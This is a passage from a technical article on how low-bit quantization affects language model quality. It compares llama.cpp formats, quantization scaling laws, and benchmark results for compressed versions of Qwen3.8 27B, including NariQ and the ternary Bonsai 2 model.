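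When the original model is weak, quantization can't lower its ratings much. The raters in the counseling study put 64 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's subject lines in the poor category at 4 bits and 75 percent at 8 bits. When both versions mostly fail, raters choose almost at random between two bad answers. The resulting win share near 50 percent reflects the model's weakness or the task's difficulty more than the success of quantization. Very easy prompts also push the win share toward 50 percent, because both versions answer them well.

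A quantized model may also actually give better answers than the original. CherryQ's 3-bit model had two more rounds of training on 20,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that Vicuna's developers had also used. This training could have improved the style of its answers even as it lost knowledge, which would fit both GPT-4's verdicts and the MMLU scores. Cui and Wang did not test this by comparing the 3-bit model with an original that had received the same extra training.

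The best evidence that quantization can improve a model without extra training is at 8 bits. Marchisio and colleagues averaged five runs and found that an 8-bit version of Command R, the 35-billion-weight model, replied in the right language 68.9 percent of the time when asked in English to use another language, compared with 66.5 percent for the original. It also translated slightly better, but its math score fell from 49.8 to 47.1. The 4-bit version's math score was 13.1 percent lower than the original's.

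With training, a 4-bit version can score about as well as the original. Counathe and colleagues' 4-bit version of Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model from Meta, averaged 58.2 percent over ten scores, against 57.4 for the original. Three of the ten scores come from one test, MRCR, and counting it once cuts the lead from 0.8 points to 0.4. The quantized version scored lower on three of the ten, including one of the two competition-math tests and a test with long documents. At 2 and 3 bits, neither Qwen3 4B nor Llama 3.1 8B matched its original's average. A version of Qwen3 4B without chat training scored 29.6 percent on five math tests at 2 bits, against 24.2 for its original, but Counathe and colleagues had trained it on worked math problems while quantizing it. At 16 bits, the same model scored 46.1 percent after training on those problems.

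## One 2-bit format applied to many models

Most people who run a 2-bit chat model download a file in a llama.cpp format such as Q2_K, which doesn't need the extra training that QUASAR and CherryQ do. In *K-Quantization and its Impact on Output Performance*, Davidsson and Nugues (2026) converted eight open chat models from Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral to these formats, from Q8_0 (8 bits) down to Q2_K. Q2_K barely reduced the response quality of one model but ruined that of two others.

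### Eight models from Q8_0 to Q2_K

Davidsson and Nugues ran three tests. They used 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. MuSR asks about stories of roughly 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries. CRUXEval asks what 800 short Python functions do with a given input. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three scores, which is the cube root of their product.

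The baseline is the Q8_0 file, because the researchers lacked the computing power to run the 16-bit originals. This probably matters little, since the Q8_0 version of Llama 3.1 8B scored within 0.2 points of the original on all five of Kurt's tests. The bits per weight below come from the file sizes, with Q8_0 counted as 8.5 bits.

| Model | Bits per weight, Q2_K | MMLU-Pro, Q8_0 | MMLU-Pro, Q3_K | MMLU-Pro, Q2_K | Perplexity, Q8_0 | Perplexity, Q2_K | Overall score kept at Q2_K |
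|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.3 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 39.5 | 8.8 | 10.2 | 95% |
| Gemma 2B | 3.8 | 14.8 | 13.8 | 11.9 | 30.0 | 39.9 | 88% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.1 | 49.9 | 48.1 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.0 | 31.4 | 29.8 | 24.1 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 106% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.0 | 55.3 | – | 38.8 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2 | 38.3 | 32.6 | 17.8 | 8.4 | 11.4 | 74% |
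| Phi-3 mini (4B) | 2.9 | 27.5 | 20.6 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 195.8 | 23% |
| Phi-3 medium (14B) | 2.9 | 47.1 | 44.5 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 57.1 | 3% |

At Q3_K, which takes about 4 bits per weight, all seven models tested kept at least 98 percent of their overall score. They differed more at Q2_K, which takes about 3 bits per weight. The three Gemma models and Mistral 7B gave acceptable results, while Llama 3 70B lost almost a fifth of its score. Llama 3 8B lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score, and both Phi-3 models stopped working.

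The Phi-3 models scored below the 10 percent or so that guessing gets on MMLU-Pro, so they probably gave no readable answer to most questions. Their perplexity also rose 12-fold and 31-fold, so formatting alone can't explain the low scores. Ardakani, Malekar and Zand (2025), in *LLMPi*, found a similar pattern when they ran small models on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and scored the models' answers to reading questions by similarity to a reference answer. At Q2_K, Phi-3 mini kept 35 percent of the original's score and wrote nonsense, Llama 3 8B kept 46 percent, and Gemma 2B kept 84 percent. On MMLU-Pro, the three models kept 22, 47 and 81 percent.

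Some of the other numbers are less reliable. Mistral's overall score rose at Q2_K only because its CRUXEval score went from 12.5 to 19.6 percent. With 800 functions, chance is unlikely to produce a gain that large, but a model doesn't get better at reading code when its weights lose precision. The 2-bit version may have put its answers in a form the scoring program could read more often. Without CRUXEval, Mistral kept 87 percent of its score. Phi-3 mini had trouble even at Q8_0, where it scored 7.7 percent on MuSR, a multiple-choice test on which guessing should score much higher.

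The Q8_0 result for Llama 3 8B is also odd. It is 5.6 points higher than the Q6_K result on MMLU-Pro and 6.2 points lower on CRUXEval, although the two files have the same perplexity. The 2-bit version kept 47 percent of the Q8_0 score on MMLU-Pro and 55 percent of the Q6_K score, a large loss against either baseline.

### Llama 3.1 8B in 14 versions

Kurt compared 13 quantized formats of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from Q3_K_S to Q8_0, with the 16-bit original, using the standard conversion command without an importance matrix. The study leaves out Q2_K and the IQ types, but it reports standard errors, which Davidsson and Nugues give only for perplexity.

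| Version | Bits per weight | GSM8K | HellaSwag (±0.4) | MMLU (±0.4) | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| F16 (original) | 16.0 | 77.6 ± 1.2 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 77.5 ± 1.2 | 72.5 | 63.4 | 7.33 |
| Q6_K | 6.6 | 78.2 ± 1.1 | 72.5 | 63.2 | 7.35 |
| Q5_1 | 6.0 | 78.5 ± 1.1 | 72.1 | 63.7 | 7.43 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.7 | 78.5 ± 1.1 | 72.3 | 62.8 | 7.40 |
| Q5_K_S | 5.6 | 75.7 ± 1.2 | 72.7 | 63.4 | 7.43 |
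| Q5_0 | 5.6 | 79.1 ± 1.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 7.43 |
| Q4_1 | 5.1 | 76.0 ± 1.2 | 71.3 | 63.2 | 7.72 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 77.4 ± 1.2 | 72.4 | 62.4 | 7.56 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.7 | 77.3 ± 1.2 | 72.8 | 62.1 | 7.62 |
| Q4_0 | 4.6 | 75.7 ± 1.2 | 71.9 | 62.2 | 7.74 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.3 | 74.1 ± 1.2 | 73.5 | 62.3 | 7.81 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 73.2 ± 1.2 | 73.4 | 62.0 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 68.3 ± 1.3 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 8.96 |

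If the errors of two GSM8K scores are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a gap must exceed 3.3 points to stand out from chance. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because all versions answered the same questions. Only the three 3-bit formats score more than 3.3 points below the original. Q5_0's 1.5-point lead over the original could easily be due to chance, as Kurt also cautions. MMLU has far more questions, so a gap there only needs to exceed 1.1 points. All three 3-bit formats and two of the 4-bit formats lost more than that.

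The Q3_K_M file is 338 MiB larger than the Q3_K_S file, but Q3_K_M lost half as much on GSM8K. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, Q3_K_S lost 5 points and Q3_K_M lost less than 2.

Q3_K_S lost 6.5 points on the humanities questions in MMLU but only 0.4 on those about science and mathematics, where the standard error is about 0.8. Yet it lost 9.3 points on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a calculation. This supports earlier evidence that low-bit models have more trouble writing an answer than recognizing one, even when both tasks involve numbers.

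The GSM8K scores in the table count a correct final number anywhere in the answer. Kurt also reports a strict score that counts only answers ending in the prescribed form. The original model's strict score was 24.6 percent, compared with 37.7 for Q5_0, 22.1 for Q3_K_S and 9.9 for Q3_K_M. These scores have little to do with the number of bits, which shows how easily a scoring program can produce a result like Mistral's on CRUXEval.

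### Larger models usually lose less

A larger model has more weights to do the same work, so errors in some of them should do less harm. *An empirical study of LLaMA3 quantization* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2024) tested this on two versions of Llama 3, which Meta trained on the same 15 trillion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five commonsense tests, where guessing would score 35 percent.

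| Version | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original, 16 bits | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| 3 bits, AWQ | 64.4 | 73.2 |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 61.7 | 70.6 |
| 3 bits, plain rounding | 40.2 | 48.0 |
| 2 bits, SliM-LLM | 40.8 | 61.5 |
| 2 bits, GPTQ | 36.2 | 45.4 |
| 2 bits, AWQ | 34.9 | 35.7 |

SliM-LLM gives more bits to the groups of weights that matter most. At an average of 2 bits, the large model kept 66 percent of its lead over guessing and the small one kept 17 percent. With AWQ, both fell to the level of guessing. Size helps only if the quantization method preserves some of the model's ability, which is also why the Qwen3 models that Zhou and colleagues quantized to 2 bits with GPTQ all did about equally badly.

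The perplexity results are less clear. With AWQ at 3 bits, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 66 percent for the 70B model and 34 percent for the 8B model. On two other text collections, it rose less for the 70B model than for the 8B model, by 16 percent compared with 26 on one and 10 percent compared with 25 on the other. The original 70B model has a perplexity of only 2.9 on WikiText-2, so it may have memorized parts of Wikipedia during training, and rounding may damage its recall of memorized text more than its prediction of other text.

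Davidsson and Nugues's results only partly support their conclusion that larger models are more resilient. Llama 3 70B did better than Llama 3 8B, but Gemma 2 27B lost more than Gemma 2 9B in both overall score and perplexity. The Gemma 2 9B file uses slightly more bits per weight (3.3 against 3.1), which could account for part of the difference. Phi-3 medium, with 14 billion weights, did much worse than Mistral 7B, so size clearly does not explain the Phi-3 results.

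### Models trained on more text

Iwan Kawrakow (ikawrakow), the developer of the K types, noticed that Llama 3 was harder to compress than any model he had worked with before. In *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K*, he measured how much each format raised the perplexity of Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. The newer model needed about one more bit per weight for the same increase. Q6_K typically raised perplexity by 0.1 to 0.15 percent in models before Llama 3, but by 0.65 percent in Llama 3.1 70B. His explanation is that Llama 3.1 learned more from its much longer training, so each of its weights holds about one more bit of information.

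Huang and colleagues found the same difference between the small models. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2:

| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original, 16 bits | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| 3 bits, AWQ | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| 3 bits, plain rounding | 6.7 | 27.9 |
| 2 bits, SliM-LLM | 16.0 | 39.7 |
| 2 bits, GPTQ | 60.5 | 210 |

Two groups had worked out formulas, known as scaling laws, for such an effect. Both predict the rise in loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, and the perplexity is its exponential, so a rise of δ in the loss multiplies the perplexity by e^δ. In the formulas, N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits.

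Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then compressed them with GPTQ. The damage fitted

δ = C × D^0.51 / N^0.34 × e^(−P/0.59),

where C is a constant. AWQ and plain rounding gave the same pattern with slightly different numbers. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) instead uses the Pythia models, whose developers published copies from many points during training. Its formula, based on more than 1,500 quantized versions of models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, is

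δ = 0.017 × D^0.53 / (N^0.23 × P^5.50).

In both formulas, quadrupling the training tokens doubles the damage, while quadrupling the weights reduces it by only 27 to 38 percent. A model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as many tokens, should therefore be slightly harder to compress. Going from 3 bits to 2 multiplies the damage by 5.4 in the first formula and 9.3 in the second.

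Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion. To keep δ the same with 7.5 times as many tokens, the first formula requires 0.59 × 0.51 × ln 7.5 = 0.6 more bits. The second requires 7.5^(0.53/5.50) = 1.21 times as many bits, for example 4.85 instead of 4. Both increases are reasonably close to the one bit that ikawrakow measured, even though the formulas were derived from far smaller models.

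More training can make a compressed model worse. It lowers the original model's loss but raises δ, the loss added by compression, and past some amount of training text, δ rises faster than the original's loss falls. According to the constants that Kumar and colleagues fitted, each additional bit multiplies that amount of text by about 5.4, while doubling the number of weights multiplies it by only 1.3.

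The formulas predict the direction of the loss much better than its size. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the second formula gives a δ of 1.9 at 3 bits, which would raise the perplexity of Llama 3 8B from 6.1 to about 42. Huang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.2 with GPTQ when each group of 128 weights had its own scale, and 13.0 without groups. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* relies on the same kind of extrapolation to forecast that 2- and 3-bit versions of models trained on 100 trillion tokens will be badly degraded. Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants are unlikely to be useful for other models and that only the trends matter.

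The Phi-3 models don't follow the trend either. Microsoft trained Phi-3 medium on 4.8 trillion tokens, about 340 per weight, while Llama 3 8B had almost 1,900 per weight, so the second formula implies twice as much damage to Llama. But at Q2_K the loss of Llama 3 8B rose by 0.31 and that of Phi-3 medium by 2.5, eight times as much. Something specific to the Phi-3 models must have interacted badly with the format, perhaps a few critical weights like the one Yu and colleagues found in Llama-7B. Davidsson and Nugues did not look for such weights. A better method might have reduced the damage to Phi-3 medium, since the later Phi-4 did far better at 2 bits in Lee and colleagues' format than with GPTQ. Even with a much stronger method, Phi-4-mini kept the smallest share of its generation score among the five models that Sukthanker and colleagues compressed.

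### The end of training may matter more than its length

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the effect both scaling laws attribute to the amount of text is due to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training so that the model can settle into a good solution.

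SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, makes it possible to separate the effect of more training data from that of a lower learning rate. Its developers kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used GPTQ to compress copies of the model saved throughout training. The 4-bit error rose quickly at the start, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and jumped when the learning rate fell. By then the model had seen more than 3,000 tokens per weight, well above Llama 3 8B's figure. In the OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion weights, the 3-bit error grew slowly while the learning rate fell gradually and rose sharply when it fell steeply.

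They then trained a model with 160 million weights on up to 100 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of text. The error at 4 bits was about the same each time. When they repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment with its original learning-rate schedule, the damage from quantization grew with the amount of text. When they instead held the learning rate constant for a long phase and then lowered it over a short one, the damage grew more slowly for a model with 70 million weights and did not grow for one with 160 million.

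Their proposed mechanism is the curvature of the loss. If the rounding errors are independent and have variance σ², the loss rises on average by ½ × σ² × tr(H), where tr(H) is the sum of the loss's curvature with respect to each weight. Fewer bits increase σ², and lowering the learning rate increases tr(H). Like the quantization error, tr(H) stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly afterwards. At a similar final loss, models trained with a higher learning rate had less curvature and degraded less at 3 and 4 bits. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues present this mechanism as a hypothesis because their evidence is a correlation.

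Averaging several copies of the weights from the constant-learning-rate phase gave a slightly worse 16-bit model than lowering the learning rate did, but a better 3-bit model. A developer who plans to release a 3-bit model could therefore average the weights instead of lowering the learning rate.

Later training stages change the result again. After its main training, SmolLM3 was trained on long documents, then general reasoning, instructions and preferences between answers. The 3-bit loss fell after the long documents, rose considerably after the reasoning stage and fell again in the last two. The published model mixes the weights from the end of training with 10 percent of those from the reasoning stage, and it lost less at 3 bits than either set of weights alone. The same format could therefore affect two chat models differently even if they have the same size and main training. Neither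 scaling law includes these stages, and the second paper lists this as a limitation.

### What would settle the question

The criticism applies most to *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, which used copies saved at different points in the same training runs. Later copies had seen more text but also had a lower learning rate, so the fitted exponent of 0.53 could reflect either or both. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of text. They also tried a linearly declining learning rate, and the damage still grew with more text, but they tested this only on their smallest model, with 30 million weights. In the tests by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, some growth also remained at 70 million weights. Perhaps the amount of text matters mainly for very small models, or for those with very many tokens per weight. The 160-million-weight model had seen at most 625 tokens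 per weight, a third as many as Llama 3 8B.

The amount of training text could also matter when a model is trained to work with low-bit weights. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that the error at 4 bits rises with the number of training tokens and falls with the size of the model, as in the other two formulas. But its models have quantized activations as well as weights, so the result does not answer the question about ordinary files, in which only the weights are quantized.

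Comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 cannot show whether the amount of training text or the learning rate determines the damage from compression, because Meta changed the text, the vocabulary and the training recipe at the same time. A better experiment would take copies of a model like SmolLM3 after 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens, lower the learning rate of both in the same way, and then compress them. The 3-bit damage should be more than three times as large in the second copy if the amount of text is responsible, and about the same in both if the learning rate is. Repeating the test with Q2_K would show whether the result holds for the files people download, since all the experiments on training rely mainly on GPTQ.

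### Models with hundreds of billions of weights

People most want to store very large mixture-of-experts models in 1 or 2 bits, because these models otherwise don't fit into ordinary computers. The Q2_K version of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face fills 94 files. By the two scaling laws, its 2.8 trillion weights should make it easier to compress than an 8-billion model trained on the same amount of text, by about half a bit to 1.2 bits at the 2-bit level. This is a very rough guess, because the largest model used to derive either formula had 12 billion weights. It is also unclear whether N should count all the weights or only those the model uses for each token.

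The Kaitchup's *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations* reports tests of about a dozen GGUF files of Qwen3.5 397B and MiniMax M2.5 on real benchmark questions, which took almost two weeks to run. The article's title mentions "Ternary Qwen3.5" and "Bricked Minimax", which suggests that the two models fared very differently. A ternary weight has three possible values, or about 1.6 bits.

Top-token agreement takes much less compute to measure, because the model doesn't have to write answers. llama.cpp prints it as "Same top p". Publishers of compressed files sometimes present such a number as accuracy. For example, Unsloth's *Dynamic 3.0 GGUFs* advertises more than 10 percent better "top-1" accuracy for Qwen3.8 27B than every other provider at the same file size. Top-1 most likely means agreement with the original model's first choice of token, and the wording doesn't make clear whether 10 percent means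 ten percentage points or a relative improvement of 10 percent.

The same caution applies to accuracy figures for 1- and 2-bit files of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, unless the publisher names the test. "80 percent accuracy" could mean that the model solves 80 percent of a set of problems, or that it would choose the same token as the original model at 80 percent of positions. Even high token agreement doesn't guarantee good answers, as the AIME results of the 2-bit Qwen3 4B in the QUASAR study showed.

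The llama.cpp tool also shows how the probability of the correct token changed across all positions, which is a better measure of quality than agreement. If increases and decreases are about equally large, quantization has mostly added noise. If the decreases are much larger, the model predicts the text less well. This still measures only prediction on a fixed text, so a publisher would have to run the model on written tasks to show that it can finish them.

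## Qwen3.8 27B from 16 bits to 1 bit, on short questions and long agent tasks

Testers have measured Qwen3.8 27B on long written tasks as well as on token agreement, which takes little compute to measure. This open model from Alibaba has about 27 billion weights and reasons at length before it answers. Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or xhigh (the default). Testers have run it at sizes from 16 bits per weight to less than 2. Some tests ask for a single answer. Others use the model as an agent, which runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, often for more than a hundred steps.

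### Five file sizes

In August 2026, Migdał, in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, compared the original with four smaller files, and on one test with a fifth. The smaller files came from the company Unsloth. He spent about $3,000 on rented GPUs. The bits per weight below assume 26.9 billion weights in the language model:

| File | Bits in the name | Size (GB) | Bits per weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
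| BF16 (original) | 16 | 55 | 16 |
| Q8_0 | 8 | 29 | 8.6 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 17 | 5.1 |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 2 | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| UD-IQ1_S | 1 | 6.2 | 1.8 |

Some of these files also contain a small module that speeds up text generation by predicting several tokens at once, which makes their bits-per-weight figures up to 0.1 too high. Even so, Migdał's "2-bit" file holds more than 3 bits per weight. It is slightly larger than a file labeled 3-bit in another publisher's upload, *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*. That file, IQ3_XXS, holds 2.96 bits per weight and takes up 10.4 GB. Migdał tested nothing between 3.2 and about 2 bits.

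Migdał used three tests. Two of them, the science test GPQA Diamond and IFBench, which checks whether an answer follows precise instructions, require one answer per question. The third, Terminal-Bench 2.1, has 89 tasks that an agent must solve on a command line. He ran them at xhigh effort with a 98,000-token context window and a three-hour limit. He kept the context cache at 16 bits for every file, so that only the weights differed.

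The original model reproduced the scores that Qwen had reported, which is a useful check on his set-up. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* lists those scores as 89.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, 79.5 on IFBench and 73.0 on Terminal-Bench. IFBench scores did not change down to the 2-bit file. GPQA Diamond scores changed little down to 4 bits, and the 2-bit file scored slightly lower. Reasoning effort made a much larger difference than the step from 16 to 4 bits.

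On Terminal-Bench, the 4-bit file matched the original and the 2-bit file did noticeably worse. On tasks both solved, the 2-bit file took about as many turns as the original but wrote about a quarter more tokens. Migdał considers its score comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though that comparison probably depends on the agent software and settings, since the older Opus 4.6 scores 78.2 percent in Qwen's own table, ahead of the uncompressed Qwen3.8.

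Migdał's charts show 95 percent Wilson intervals. For a share *p* of *n* tasks, with z = 1.96, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

This interval never extends below 0 or above 100 percent, unlike the simpler one of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A model that solves 65 of the 89 tasks (73 percent) has an interval of 63 to 81 percent. Migdał calls these intervals very conservative for the noise between runs. They also cover luck in the choice of tasks, which affects all the files alike. With only 89 tasks, the test could still have missed a real loss of a few points at 4 bits.

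On GPQA Diamond, where guessing scores 25 percent, the larger 1-bit file, UD-IQ1_M, scored about 25 percent and the 6.2 GB file scored lower. Both did worse at xhigh effort than at low effort because they more often reasoned until they ran out of tokens and returned an empty answer. They were also the most expensive files to run on the short tests, at $143 and $167, compared with $80 for the original.

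### Unsloth's newer files

On August 19, Unsloth replaced the 2-, 4- and 8-bit files that Migdał had tested with new ones, which it calls Dynamic 3.0. The new UD-Q2_K_XL takes 9.83 GB instead of 10.7 GB. According to Unsloth (2026), the precision of each layer is better chosen in the new files, and they use an importance matrix from new calibration text that covers agentic coding, chat and several languages. The company says it did not train on this text. It released another revision, V3.1, in November.

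Unsloth now warns against judging its files by token agreement alone. In its alternative measure, Divergence-300, the original and quantized models each write 32 tokens for each of 300 prompts, always choosing the most likely token. The prompts come from agent tasks, competition mathematics and long documents, and Unsloth kept them out of the calibration text. The measure appears to be the share of prompts on which all 32 tokens match. It falls from about 25 percent for UD-Q2_K_XL to less than 10 percent for the next smaller file, UD-IQ2_S.

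Unsloth also gives an example in which 77 percent of tokens agree but only 8 percent of prompts match over all 32 tokens. If disagreements were independent, only 0.77³² = 0.02 percent of prompts would match in full. The disagreements must therefore cluster heavily, with some passages identical and others diverging almost at once.

Unsloth advises against using its 1-bit files of Qwen3.8 27B as agents, because they get stuck in loops and either fail to call tools or can't stop calling them. It recommends them only for very short factual questions. It reports much better results at 1 bit for some other models. For example, it reports that a 1-bit version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 65.8 percent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks. An earlier release in the V4 Flash series has 284 billion weights, about ten times as many as Qwen3.8 27B.

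On DeepSWE, Qwen3.8 27B solved fewer tasks at each lower number of bits per weight. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) lists Unsloth's results by actual bits per weight. The original model solved an average of 45.7 of the 113 tasks. The 3.80-bit file solved 93 percent as many, the 3.47-bit file 85 percent, the 2.85-bit file 72 percent, the 2.50-bit file 54 percent and the 2.27-bit file 32 percent. Unsloth made the files it tested, and Kim read some of the figures off a chart, to within about half a task.

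### Calibrating on an agent's own sessions

Kim works for Nari Labs, which released its own low-bit files of the model in November 2026 as Nari Labs' *Qwen3.8-27B-NariQ-GGUF*. They hold 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 bits per weight and take 10.1, 8.4 and 6.8 GB. They need the company's own version of llama.cpp. The method, NariQ, builds on the trellis codes of QTIP and the rounding of YAQA, but it uses calibration text that resembles the work the model will do:

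1. The original model works as a coding agent on open-source projects, and Nari Labs records the sessions. It removes every project that also appears in DeepSWE.
2. For each layer, the method estimates how much rounding the weights would change the model's predictions in these sessions.
3. It gives each layer between 2 and 5 bits or so, whichever combination does the least harm within the size of the file.
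4. With the codes fixed, it adjusts the scales by training them to reproduce the original's next-token probabilities.

Much of a session is files and command output that the model reads but did not write, so NariQ measures the KL divergence only at the tokens the model wrote. The other text stays in the context, but the quantized model doesn't need to predict it well.

The second step uses the same approximation as GPTQ. If E is the rounding error of a layer and H the curvature of the loss, rounding raises the loss by about ½E·HE. H is far too large to compute, but the gradient G of the loss, which training software provides, is approximately HE. Multiplying ½G by the difference between the layer's weights at two precisions gives ½E·HE minus a term that depends on how similar the rounding errors at the two precisions are. In the four weight matrices that Kim checked, these errors were almost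 unrelated, so what remains is the increase in loss from rounding that layer. Each extra bit divides this increase by about four.

Suppose two layers of equal size have errors of 8 and 1 units at 3 bits, a total of 9. Using 4 bits for the first and 2 for the second keeps the file the same size, but the errors become about 2 and 4, a total of 6.

NariQ treats the output layer similarly. This layer computes a probability for each of 248,320 tokens, but only about 13 percent of them appeared in the model's output during calibration. NariQ therefore sorts the tokens into 16 bands by how likely the model is to use them and stores the likelier ones more precisely. Every band keeps at least 2 bits, because 1 bit made predictions worse on text with rare tokens, such as text in other languages.

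The last step is a mild form of training, similar to the recovery stage that Sukthanker and colleagues used. It sets NariQ apart from ordinary llama.cpp files, although Kim classes it as post-training quantization. The choice of text mattered here too. A 2.0-bit file adjusted on coding sessions alone scored 77.3 percent on AIME problems, and the score rose to 86.0 percent when 30 percent of the text came from mathematics, science, chat and other general prompts. The original model scores 97.7 percent.

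Kim tested the files with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the program that drives the model. A DeepSWE task takes an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes on average, and each model got one attempt per task. For Terminal-Bench, Kim used 82 of the tasks with three attempts each. The table shows the main results, all from the maker:

| Version | DeepSWE tasks solved (of 113) | DeepSWE, new tests passed | Terminal-Bench | AIME | MGSM (math in several languages) |
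|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, 16 bits | 44 | 83.0% | 62.6% | 97.7% | 94.0% |
| NariQ, 3.0 bits | 47 | 84.9% | 63.8% | 98.3% | 93.1% |
| NariQ, 2.5 bits | 46 | 84.5% | 60.2% | 96.5% | 91.8% |
| NariQ, 2.0 bits | 33 | 75.7% | 52.4% | 86.0% | 90.6% |

The 3.0- and 2.5-bit files matched the original within the error of the tests, though they could still be worse. On DeepSWE, they passed 1.9 and 1.5 points more of the new tests than the original, with standard errors of 3.2 and 3.6 points. On Terminal-Bench, the 2.5-bit file scored 2.4 points lower than the original with a standard error of 3.2, so the true gap could be almost 9 points. The 2.0-bit file lost 7.3 points on DeepSWE, just over two standard errors, and 10.2 points on Terminal-Bench, almost three standard errors.

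Kim also measured the KL divergence of other makers' files on agent sessions that were not used to calibrate NariQ. The next table lists these measurements with the results of the two agent tests. Each share compares a file with the original in the same set of tests. The shares for Nari Labs' files come from its own tests, and the rest come from Unsloth's. GSQ-RCO files come from a research group at IST Austria, and EXL3 is the format of another program for running models.

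| File | Bits per weight | KL divergence | DeepSWE tasks solved, share of original | Terminal-Bench, share of original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NariQ 3.0 | 3.00 | 0.006 | 107% | 102% |
| NariQ 2.5 | 2.50 | 0.012 | 105% | 96% |
| NariQ 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.028 | 75% | 84% |
| Unsloth UD-Q2_K_XL | 2.85 | 0.028 | 72% | 90% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS | 3.00 | 0.028 | 63% | 87% |
| Unsloth UD-IQ2_S | 2.50 | 0.045 | 54% | 75% |
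| EXL3 2.20 | 2.91 | 0.048 | 24% | 73% |
| Unsloth UD-IQ2_XS | 2.27 | 0.059 | 32% | 69% |

The two sets of tests used different agent programs and numbers of attempts, so directly comparing the shares of tasks solved is risky. The divergences make the comparison more credible, because NariQ's 2.0-bit file and Unsloth's 2.85-bit file are equally far from the original and solved about the same share of tasks. If that relationship holds, NariQ needs almost one bit less per weight to match the quality of Unsloth's files.

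Kim argues that a better storage format alone could not have achieved this, because trellis codes are already within about 10 percent of the theoretical limit at 2 bits. The poor result of the EXL3 file, which also uses a trellis, supports the argument. But in Kim's development tests at 3 bits, switching to trellis codes reduced the divergence by a factor of 3.2, and all the later changes together reduced it by a factor of 2.7. The format and the calibration seem to matter about equally. The only results so far are for one model and come from the company that made the files. Kim lists tests with other models and agent programs as future work.

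### A ternary model at 5.9 GB

The smallest version with good reported scores is Ternary Bonsai 2 27B, which PrismML released on September 17, 2026. Each weight is −1, 0 or +1 times a 16-bit scale shared by a group of weights. Including the scales, the file averages 1.76 bits per weight. According to PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B*, the model averages 83.9 over 20 tests, which is 98.2 percent of the original Qwen3.8 27B's 85.4.

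| Tests (maker's figures) | Bonsai 2 | Original | Retention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool use (2 tests) | 77.6 | 79.7 | 97% |
| Coding (4) | 81.6 | 82.2 | 99% |
| Instruction following (2) | 82.7 | 81.3 | 102% |
| Knowledge and reasoning (3) | 84.0 | 86.7 | 97% |
| Math (4) | 96.6 | 97.1 | 99% |
| Vision (5) | 78.6 | 81.6 | 96% |

Unsloth's 1-bit file, made without training, is about the same size as Bonsai 2 but scored no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond. Bonsai 2 did so much better that PrismML almost certainly trained the weights further, although its description of what changed since the first Bonsai model mentions only a stronger starting model and better results. Bonsai 2 is therefore best treated as a trained model rather than an ordinary file of 1.8 bits per weight.

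PrismML calls the result practically "lossless" and claims strong performance on long agent tasks, but the 20 tests don't include DeepSWE or Terminal-Bench. The two tests of tool use count for a tenth of the average. Several of the others, such as GSM8K, are so easy for the original that a compressed model can get worse without its score dropping much. The same problem affects the AIME 2026 results for the IQ3_XXS file mentioned above and its 2.48-bit companion, which both score 100 percent according to their publisher.

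### Why long tasks lose more

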